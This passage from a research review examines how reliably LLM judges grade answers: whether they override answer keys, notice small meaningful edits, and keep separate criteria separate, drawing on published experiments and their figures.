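| A judge that follows only its own knowledge | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 76.0% | 92.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B comes closest to grading answers on whether they are true instead of whether they match the key. GPT-4o behaves as if an answer must be true and also match the key, so it rejects most answers that meet only one of these conditions. The small Qwen model usually accepts an answer that meets either one. On average, GPT-4o and the Qwen model are both right about half the time, but GPT-4o mostly errs by rejecting false answers that match the key, while the Qwen model mostly errs by accepting true answers that don't.

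GPT-4o might also be rejecting every answer because a nonsensical key makes the whole item look faulty. Results on NQ-Open give this some support. GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the false answers that matched a plausible key, compared with 26.8% for random keys, even though it had judged both kinds of key to be wrong.

### The role of the judge's knowledge

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judge's own knowledge, and some of their comparisons support this. When they replaced people's names in the keys with famous or obscure ones, every judge lost more accuracy with the famous names. A model has learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson that conflicts with a key saying he played the Elephant Man. On FreshQA, judges lost more accuracy on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

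They also asked each judge the questions without a key, and where its answer differed from the original key, they made that answer the new key. On NQ-Open, judges were about as accurate with the new keys as with the originals, so replacing a key does no harm in itself. But a judge that always put its own knowledge first should have done worse with the original keys, because they contradicted its answers to these questions. Perhaps many of the judges' answers were guesses, or were close to the key. In one example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" and the key was "separationism".

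*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found a similar problem without swapping any answer keys. GPT-4o graded answers to questions about passages, some of which contained false claims. On 50 examples, its agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the key was "Yes". The graded answer also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was wrong and could be harmful. The proxy question here may have been whether the advice was safe, rather than whether "yes" was true.

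### Prompt remedies

The standard grading prompt, which OpenAI wrote for its SimpleQA benchmark, doesn't tell the judge what to do if the key looks wrong, so some of the failures could come from an ambiguous instruction. Lee and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with a prompt that told it to use only the key and not its own knowledge. With random keys, the loss of accuracy shrank by 30% to 40%, for example from 48.7 to 34.1 points on SciQ. With plausible keys, it shrank by less than two points on every dataset. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the problem, but GPT-4o still overrode many keys when explicitly told not to.

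Adding worked examples with swapped keys made little difference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the loss with plausible keys on all four datasets, including from 13.0 to 8.1 points on NQ-Open. With random keys, it reduced the loss on PopQA but increased it on the other three datasets, to 66.2 points on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the key. A majority vote over several reasoned verdicts did not solve the problem either.

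### Small judges with a correct key

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about judges that are given an answer key. Lin built a tool that uses an expensive model once, to extract questions and rubrics from exam papers, and cheaper models for all the grading. Each rubric includes the official answer if the exam board published one, and any scoring criteria.

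The experiment used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six configurations then graded all six sets of answers, a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers three times, which gave 3,456 verdicts.

The choice of judge had little effect on the scores. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. The expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones. Luna's answers scored higher by 0.143 of full marks when it used more reasoning effort, but giving a judge more reasoning effort changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006.

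Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than differences between judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the detailed criteria added almost nothing to reliability. Without the criteria or the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Reasoning effort also mattered more, because each judge had to work out the answer for itself.

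The judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a maths question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that they could only check against the key, the spread of scores fell to about a third. However, the finding that the judges rely almost entirely on the key is based on few questions. Only five of the 12 produced real differences between the writers, and three were writing tasks with no official answer. Lin also had no human markers for comparison, so the study shows that the judges were consistent but not that an examiner would agree with them.

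Other work supports giving judges a correct key. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write reference answers and grade models' responses. With these references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without them. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a key give too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a key changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, generally towards human annotators' decisions.

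### Why both results can hold

Lin never gave the judges a deliberately wrong key. The key matched the judges' own answers on the questions they could solve, and they probably had no firm answer on the others, so the results don't show what a judge does when it is confident that the key is wrong.

In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B graded correctly 99.5% of the time with the original SciQ keys, and GPT-5 did so 97.6% of the time. With random keys, Qwen-2.5-7B fell to 57.2%, while GPT-5 stayed at 95.3%. A cheap judge can therefore replace an expensive one as long as the keys are right, but testing it with correct keys doesn't show how it will grade when a key is wrong. Lin's judges are newer than GPT-5 and might follow wrong keys as well as GPT-5 did. Changing some of the official answers and grading the same sheets again would show whether they do.

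### When overriding the key helps

Real answer keys are sometimes wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to 40 maths and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Someone who wants to know which responses are correct might prefer a judge that detects such errors.

But overriding the key helps only if the judge is right more often than the key when they disagree. Suppose 4 of 100 keys are wrong, and the judge answers those four questions correctly but is confidently wrong about six others. If it always overrides the key, it will correct four errors and introduce six.

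A judge that detects a wrong key may still grade incorrectly. GPT-4o rejected most of the false answers that matched a random key, but it also rejected most of the true answers. With plausible keys on NQ-Open, it accepted only 3.4% of the true answers. When Krumdick and colleagues edited expert references to make them wrong, the judges' agreement with experts fell from a kappa of 0.69 with the correct references to 0.21. Without any reference, it was 0.46. Judges that ignored the false references should have stayed near 0.46, while judges that always followed them would have rejected nearly every correct response, putting kappa near zero. The observed kappa lies between these values, so the judges evidently followed the false references only some of the time.

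Overriding the answer key does the most damage when the key is right for reasons the judge can't know. A fact may have changed since the judge was trained, or the dataset may use counterfactual answers to test whether the tested model relies on the text it is given. The score then depends partly on the judge's knowledge, so changing the judge can change the results even if the questions and keys stay the same. Sun and colleagues also warn against the opposite extreme, because a model that follows whatever is in its prompt is easier to manipulate with planted instructions.

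An audit separate from grading can use the judge's knowledge without letting it alter the scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one in which OpenAI's o1 read each question with its key and several sample responses, then decided whether the question was valid. The researchers tested this on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because automated grading had failed to recognise equivalent answers, and only about one had a wrong key. o1 was right 98% of the time when it flagged a question as invalid. A person can then correct the key and grade every model against the corrected version.

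### Correct answers that the key leaves out

A key can also be right but incomplete, and then a judge that follows it too closely will reject correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) collected 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong but their annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.291 and 0.339 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them between 0.645 and 0.780.

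The low scores are right if the criterion is whether the answer matches the list, but they are mistakes if the evaluator wants to know whether the answer is correct. In that case, "does it match the list?" is a proxy question. In a larger set of 624 answers, a judge that used only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. A match with a reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

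Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm around this difference. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also makes a serious error about what was asked. Otherwise, it uses a note based on Wikipedia, which another model call wrote without seeing the answer. If the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't settle whether it is correct, the judge uses its own knowledge, but a "correct" verdict then scores only 0.75. The judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

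Counting correct and incorrect answers equally, FactForm's average error on new answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that used only references. Its advantage came from answers the dataset had marked wrong, about 30% of which were correct. On answers the dataset had marked correct, the reference-only judge did better, with an error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Retrieval is therefore most useful when the references are incomplete or out of date.

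No list of references can include every good answer to an open-ended task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Seeing the original article made the judges' complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. With summaries, a judge that treats the reference as an answer key may report harmless differences as errors.

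## Does the verdict change when the response changes in the respect that is graded?

A grader can have the right criterion and answer key and still overlook the detail in the response that decides the verdict. To test for this, researchers keep the criterion fixed and make a small edit to a response that meets it, so that it no longer does. The correct verdict changes, but the answer to a proxy question usually stays the same. Researchers also make edits that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as formatting changes, to see how often it changes anyway.

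*A Judge Should Know What Changed* combines the two tests in a pair of measures:

- invariance: S = (harmless edits that leave the verdict the same) / (all harmless edits)
- response sensitivity: R = (meaningful edits that change the verdict) / (all meaningful edits)

### Why each measure needs the other

R is informative only when it exceeds 1 − S, the rate at which harmless edits change the verdict. A judge that always answers "met" has S = 1 and R = 0 because it ignores the response. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit, even an extra blank line, has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging S and R gives each a score of 0.5. More generally, any judge that changes its verdict equally often after harmless and meaningful edits has S + R = 1.

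The paper describes sensitivity as unmeasured in judges, but Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had already measured both in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4 Turbo introduce 22 kinds of error into good answers, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas, and students checked the results by hand. They also collected 516 harmless edits. The table shows S and R for some of their judges, and R covers only factual errors. For judges with a reference answer, any score below full marks counts as a reaction to the edit.

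| Judge | S | R, factual errors | R − (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no rubric | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a rubric | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a reference answer | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reference answer | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Llama 3 70B caught 99% of the factual errors, but it also marked down 87% of the harmless edits, so it behaved almost like a judge that lowers its score after any change.

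Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 Turbo detected errors better without a rubric. The rubric lowered R but raised S by more, so it mainly made GPT-4 Turbo less likely to change its score at all. By the measure in the last column, the rubric helped with factual errors and with reasoning errors (from 0.46 to 0.63), but hurt slightly with faults in long-form writing (from 0.14 to 0.11). The rubric also limited scores to a range of 1 to 3, which could hide small differences, although extending the range to 5 helped only slightly.

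Judges differ in how readily they change a verdict, so comparing R at their default settings can favour the less stable judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore asks each judge for a numerical grade, which the researchers turn into a verdict using a cut-off they choose. S and R vary with the cut-off, so the researchers compare judges at cut-offs where S is at least 0.90, which they call matched invariance.

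### Small edits to scientific claims

The criterion in this study is that a scientific claim must not go beyond its evidence. A scope edit broadens a claim, for example by changing "The method may improve performance in this basin" to "The method may improve performance in all basins." A strength edit makes the original claim more certain by changing it to "The method improves performance in this basin." Neither edit changes how useful or well written the sentence seems.

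One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people who didn't know which sentence was the edit then decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. If a model had made this decision, the experiment would have measured only whether judges agree with that model. At least two of the three people confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 pairs.

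The researchers kept only 96 of the 190 harmless pairs. They dropped edits that padded a sentence or restated a term in more detail, because the annotators disagreed about them too often. The remaining harmless edits changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. The figures for S therefore do not cover length, one of the best-known influences on judges, and may be too high.

Seven judges, from model families that had not written or checked the edits, graded the sentences across four domains.

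| Judge | S | R, all edits | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
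| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 31.9% of the meaningful edits and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so they did respond to the content. But they missed about two-thirds of the changes that the annotators had recognised. Bagaria and colleagues found a similar failure rate when they reversed the response, though they had no harmless edits for comparison.

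The annotators had an easier task than the judges. They saw both sentences side by side, which makes a missing "may" easy to spot, while the judges graded each sentence separately. No people graded one sentence at a time, so it is hard to say how far 0.319 falls short of human performance.

The grades also limit what R can show. GLM-4.7 Flash's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, so its verdicts could not reflect small differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine usable cut-offs, but when it graded the same sentence again at temperature zero, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Its S of 0.917 suggests most of this variation was too small to cross the cut-off. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the results may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026.

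Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested some larger judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on responses rewritten to reverse the right verdict. On average, four judges got 50% of these rewrites right in FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests, and 63% in HarmBench, which covers harmful content more broadly. They also did poorly on paraphrases that kept the meaning, getting 57.5% right in FORTRESS and 71.7% in HarmBench. Each test used only about ten responses, so these differences are too small to show that the judges had more trouble with changes in meaning than with paraphrases.

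### Claims that cover more and claims that commit harder

The judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* missed strength edits more often than scope edits. The gap in R averages 0.121 and has the same sign for all seven judges, although it is only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap below 0.10 would refute their hypothesis. The average is above that threshold, but the plausible range is 0.052 to 0.189, so the true gap could be below it.

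Length does not seem to explain the gap. Scope edits tended to lengthen the sentence and strength edits to shorten it. Judges gave slightly better grades to longer sentences, which should have made the scope edits harder to catch. The gap also appeared when only edits that lengthened the sentence were compared (0.149) and when only edits that shortened it were compared (0.073).

The individual edits vary more than the two averages suggest.

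| Edit | Kind | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 0.445 |
| Turn one observation into a general property | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 0.379 |
| Add an intensifier such as "substantially" | Strength | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 0.210 |

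Removing a condition counts as a strength edit here, but "the method works" arguably covers more situations than "the method works in wet years". Counting it as a scope edit would raise the gap to about 0.16. After seeing the results, the researchers also tried separating edits that change an explicit statement of scope from those that change a word for certainty or degree. This grouping accounted for 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the original. The judges clearly find some kinds of overclaiming harder to detect than others, but how to group those kinds is less certain.

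*RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific writing, gives some outside support for separating the two kinds. More exaggerated claims contained more words for certainty, such as "will", and for extent, such as "fully". The match is loose because "fully" is closer to an intensifier than to a reference to a wider population.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* also says in its abstract that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but this was a prediction about an experiment that had not yet been run.

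### What surface features reveal about the labels

Judges can miss many small changes and still agree well with the labels in standard test sets, because the two responses in a typical test pair differ in many ways at once. A judge can often pick the labelled winner without noticing the detail that matters. The same researchers measured how much of this agreement is possible without understanding the responses at all.

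They trained three simple predictors on the labels of public test sets and tested them on held-out examples. One predictor used only length, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters. The table gives the best result for each test set where the task is to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would be right half the time.

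| Test set | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper gives this range, 55% to 67%, for five public sets, but one of them, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because it rates responses one at a time. RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because its designers varied the style of each response. RewardBench's designers tried to stop longer responses from winning but overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

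These figures change how to read an agreement score. A judge that agrees with 70% of MT-Bench's human votes beats a coin by 20 points but beats the surface predictor by less than three. The researchers propose reporting the room that remains, which they call validation power:

validation power = (human agreement with the labels) − (best surface predictor's agreement with the labels)

If validation power is close to zero, even a very high agreement score is little evidence of whether the judge applies the criterion. In one extreme case, the surface predictor was right 99.6% of the time on a set of claims whose labels came from how each response was produced.

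These results don't show that judges rely on surface features. The predictors were trained on each set's own labels, which a judge normally does not see, and they transferred poorly to another set in the two cases where the researchers could test this. Surface features can also correlate with real quality. For example, a longer answer may be better because it covers more.

### Negated, cut and padded answers

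Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, made much larger changes to answers on HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts at random or added irrelevant text, and then graded the answers again. As the share of reversed sentences grew, scores fell with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to change before the score fell by 25%.

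The graders' weak response to padding may be correct under the rubric, although the lay summary of *RubricRobustness* calls it a blind spot. An answer that lists the warning signs after ankle surgery still lists them if someone adds a paragraph about gardening, so a grader that applied the criterion for listing them literally would still mark it as met. If irrelevant text should lower the score, the rubric needs a criterion that penalizes it.

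The lower scores for answers with reversed sentences are reassuring, but they are weak evidence against substitution. Reversing the medical advice in an answer makes it worse by almost any standard, so a judge that graded only usefulness would also lower the score.

Cutting one part of an answer is a better test. *RubricAtlas* (2026) describes such an experiment on 30 long research reports, each graded on a series of questions. The researchers deleted everything that answered one question and had two judges grade the whole report again. The average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores on questions that did not depend on the deleted text changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges regraded an unchanged report. A judge that graded only the report's overall quality would have lowered those scores too.

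The same study found no detectable change in score from adding 40% irrelevant text, although with 30 reports it could rule out only effects larger than about 3 points. These judges evidently responded to whether the required content was present. However, a missing analysis is much easier to notice than a missing word such as "may".

### Overlooked edits or a different question?

A verdict that stays the same after a meaningful edit is consistent with substitution, but the judge may have been applying the criterion and failed to detect the edit, or detected it and treated it as too minor to change the verdict.

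Judges sometimes seem to detect a fault without lowering the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues found explanations that identified an error even though the score had not fallen, but the explanations also missed many errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with expert markers on students' maths solutions, describes two cases in which the judge identified the student's key mistake and still gave too many points. In an early version of *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the model that checked the edits rejected all 12 strength edits. Each time, it identified the change but judged that it didn't matter.

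The later version of that check seems to suggest that models often miss the edits entirely. Given both sentences, the checking model detected 24.1% of scope edits and only 8.8% of strength edits. However, the question in the printed prompt is whether the second sentence's "scope" is broader, narrower or the same. By the study's definition, a strength edit leaves the scope unchanged, so "same" is the correct answer. The paper also describes the judges' grades as showing how well "scoped" a sentence is. If the judges' prompt used the word this way, some of the 0.121 gap could come from judges that took the question literally.

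The information needed for a verdict can also be present inside a model without affecting its answer. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade how strong the evidence was for medical claims. Their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations had a median score of 71.8, where chance is 50 and perfect is 100. But the classifier relied largely on wording and did not carry over to new topics, so it may have detected words that tend to accompany weak evidence, without the models having any usable estimate of the evidence's strength. Running such a classifier on a judge would show whether an edit to a response is detectable in the judge's activations, but not whether the judge understood the edit.

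Even when a verdict changes, it may change for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges looked for answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. Qwen2.5 14B complained about 62% of the faulty answers and a Gemma model about 76%. The rates fell to 33% and 24% when the judge also had to give the right reason. The program that checked the reasons agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain. R has the same weakness because it counts every verdict that changes after a meaningful edit, whatever the cause.

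A better test would give the judge three tasks in separate conversations. In the first, it would compare both sentences and choose which claims more. In the second, a note would point out the difference, and the judge would decide whether each sentence stays within the evidence. In the third, it would grade each sentence separately, as in the original experiment. A judge that fails the first task cannot reliably detect the edits. One that passes the first but fails the second detects them but applies a different standard. If it passes both and still gives the wrong grades, neither explanation is enough, and substitution becomes more plausible.

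The direction in which the grades move would then help identify the proxy question. Removing "may" makes a claim sound more confident, so a judge that grades confidence should give the edited sentence a higher grade, although the criterion calls for a lower one. If the judge had only failed to detect the edit, its grades should rise about as often as they fall. Researchers could also make equally small edits that change how confident a sentence sounds but not what it claims. A judge that can't detect small edits should miss these too, while one that grades confidence instead of the criterion should respond to them.

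## Are scores on separate criteria really separate?

If an LLM judge scores an essay for grammar, argument and structure by forming one general impression and repeating it under each heading, its three scores carry only one piece of information. This would be an extreme halo effect, in which the judge answers the same proxy question in place of every criterion. One way to test for it is to damage a response in one respect and see whether the scores for its other qualities stay the same.

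### Damage to one quality at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, suspected that LLM judges confuse criteria after GPT-3.5 scored news summaries from SummEval, a benchmark with expert ratings of fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. For most pairs of criteria, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' ratings did. Its scores on one criterion also sometimes matched the experts' ratings of a different criterion better than their ratings of the same one.

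To test this, the researchers defined 11 criteria, some of which include others. Readability includes fluency, for example, and fluency includes grammaticality, so a spelling mistake should lower the scores for all three but not the score for contradicting the source. The researchers then had GPT-4 damage 1,000 good texts in 18 ways. Annotators judged from a sample which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When they were given detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

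The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on average, on a five-point scale.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradictions | No invented content | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.09 |
| Unsupported extra details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.39 |
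| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If GPT-3.5 had just repeated its overall judgment, all the scores in a row would have fallen by about the same amount. The row for conflicting facts comes close to this pattern. A summary that recommends the wrong brand of tablet can still be grammatical, but its grammar score fell by 2.78 points. Spelling mistakes also lowered scores that they shouldn't have, but by very different amounts, so GPT-3.5 did distinguish between the criteria to some extent. In the last row, putting sentences in the wrong order hardly changed any score, even though it should make a text less coherent.

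GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for grading, hardly distinguished between the criteria. Instructions to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

Hu and colleagues also left the criterion blank, and scores still fell in much the same way. They conclude that the models have a default way of evaluating text that is especially sensitive to grammatical errors and contradictions. This is better evidence of substitution than a high correlation between criteria, because it compares the judge's scores on a stated criterion with its scores when none is specified. However, the models are old, and contradicting the source is a more obvious fault than most that a judge has to find.

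### What the wording of the criterion adds

The generic prompt is also the starting point for Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, who asked how much a judge gains from being told what to grade. They used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, and scored the responses in four ways:

- perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model finds a text, with no grading prompt at all
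- a generic prompt to rate the quality of the response
- a prompt that also names the criterion, such as "logicality"
- a full rubric that defines the criterion and describes each score

The table gives the average correlation with the human ratings for five of the models.

| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
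| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo's correlation under the generic prompt was already 88% of its correlation under the full rubric. Naming the criterion produced nearly all of the remaining gain, perhaps because GPT-4 Turbo had already learned what words like "fluency" mean. Across the six models that received all three prompts, the average correlation was 0.30 with the generic prompt, 0.34 with the criterion's name, and 0.36 with the full rubric.

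Human ratings of different qualities also tend to rise and fall together, so a score for general quality will agree fairly well with all of them. Even a judge that applied each criterion faithfully might therefore gain little from the rubric, so a small gain doesn't show that the judges mostly ignore it.

Rubrics helped more when the criterion was unusual or the task was complicated. With the full rubric instead of the generic prompt, the average correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.340 on a set of stories and from 0.294 to 0.392 on reasoning problems. The correlation for the completeness criterion stayed at about 0.71 with all three prompts. Among the criteria that Murugadoss and colleagues list, the correlation rose most for harmlessness, from 0.486 to 0.928, but perplexity had a correlation of 1.000 on that criterion, which suggests there were very few examples.

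The oddest result was for readability, where perplexity correlated with the human ratings at 0.731, compared with 0.341 for judges using the full rubric. The models' word predictions evidently contained information about readability that was missing from their scores.

### Predicting the overall verdict

Many judges give an overall verdict after scoring the separate criteria. If the verdict combines those scores, they should predict it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the accuracy of this prediction schematic adherence. They measured it on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Judges compared each answer with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each comparison became a score from 1 to 5.

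A regression finds the weights that best predict the overall score:

predicted overall score = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style

The measure of success is R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the overall scores and their mean)

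Feuer and colleagues also tried a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, and used the higher of the two R² values. A small example with the simpler version and two criteria shows how the calculation works.

| Comparison | Correctness | Style | Judge A, overall | Judge B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

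Judge A averages the two criteria, so the regression predicts every overall score exactly and R² is 1. For judge B, the best prediction is 1.5 + 0.5 × style, with no weight on correctness. The predictions are 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5, each off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squared differences between judge B's overall scores and their mean of 3 add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

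The real judges varied widely.

| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their rubrics. A low R² means that something other than a fixed combination of the criterion scores, possibly a proxy question, affected the verdict. But the prompt also included an instruction to consider how much each criterion mattered for the task. A judge that put correctness first on a maths problem and style first on a poem would be following this instruction, and no single set of weights would predict its verdicts well.

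Missing scores may also have lowered R². When the program could not extract a score from the judge's reply, it recorded "no preference". This happened for between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, depending on the setting. If the program recovered the overall verdict but not the criterion scores, the regression would have had little information for predicting that verdict. Missing scores can't be the whole explanation, because extraction failed for at most about 5% of QwQ-32B's scores and its R² was still below 0.5. Random variation in the overall verdict would also lower R².

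Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar later attributed low schematic adherence mainly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design (*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, 2026). The choice of judge must matter too, since R² differed more than fivefold between judges using the same rubric.

Feuer and colleagues also found that R² rose to 0.998 when they converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, and they warn that the ranking hides the judges' inconsistency. Some of the increase in R² is expected. Averaging over many questions removes random variation, and with only 10 to 12 models in each set, a regression with five criteria could fit their ratings closely.

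### When a high R² is misleading

A judge could base all five criterion scores and the overall verdict on a single impression of a response. The regression would then predict its verdicts perfectly, even though the rubric had no effect on them. Schematic adherence therefore shows whether the overall verdict is consistent with the criterion scores, but not whether those scores measure different things.

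Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, but their prompt told the judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which encourages those two scores to move together. One set of models also ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent answer will do badly on nearly every criterion, so even a perfect judge would produce high correlations on such a set.

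In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma studied whether judges build their overall scores from their scores on individual criteria. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The criterion scores predicted the overall scores well, with an R² between 0.755 and 0.934. But the judges ranked the criteria by importance quite differently from people. Kendall's τ between the judges' and people's rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

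Bhat and Varma then damaged particular qualities of the responses and found that judges with predictable overall scores did not always react correctly to the damage. A judge can therefore have a high R² on existing responses even if it forms its overall score in some other way and produces criterion scores to match. The structure of the rubric explained 38.4% of the variation in how scores combined, while the choice of model explained 2.2%. The rubric's effect may be one reason R² was much lower on Arena-Hard Auto, where judges compared answers and could adjust the weights for each task.

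In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), Llama 3 ranked summaries of Java code on five criteria. Four of the rankings, including accuracy and adequacy, had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the combined ranking. Conciseness was the exception, at 0.40, so the five rankings evidently do not all reflect one overall judgment of quality. The other four still could, or good summaries could really have all four qualities.

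### Halo in essay scores

Essays are a better test because researchers can compare judges with trained human raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges each score 977 Brazilian school essays three times on the five competencies of the national ENEM exam. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable method afterwards.

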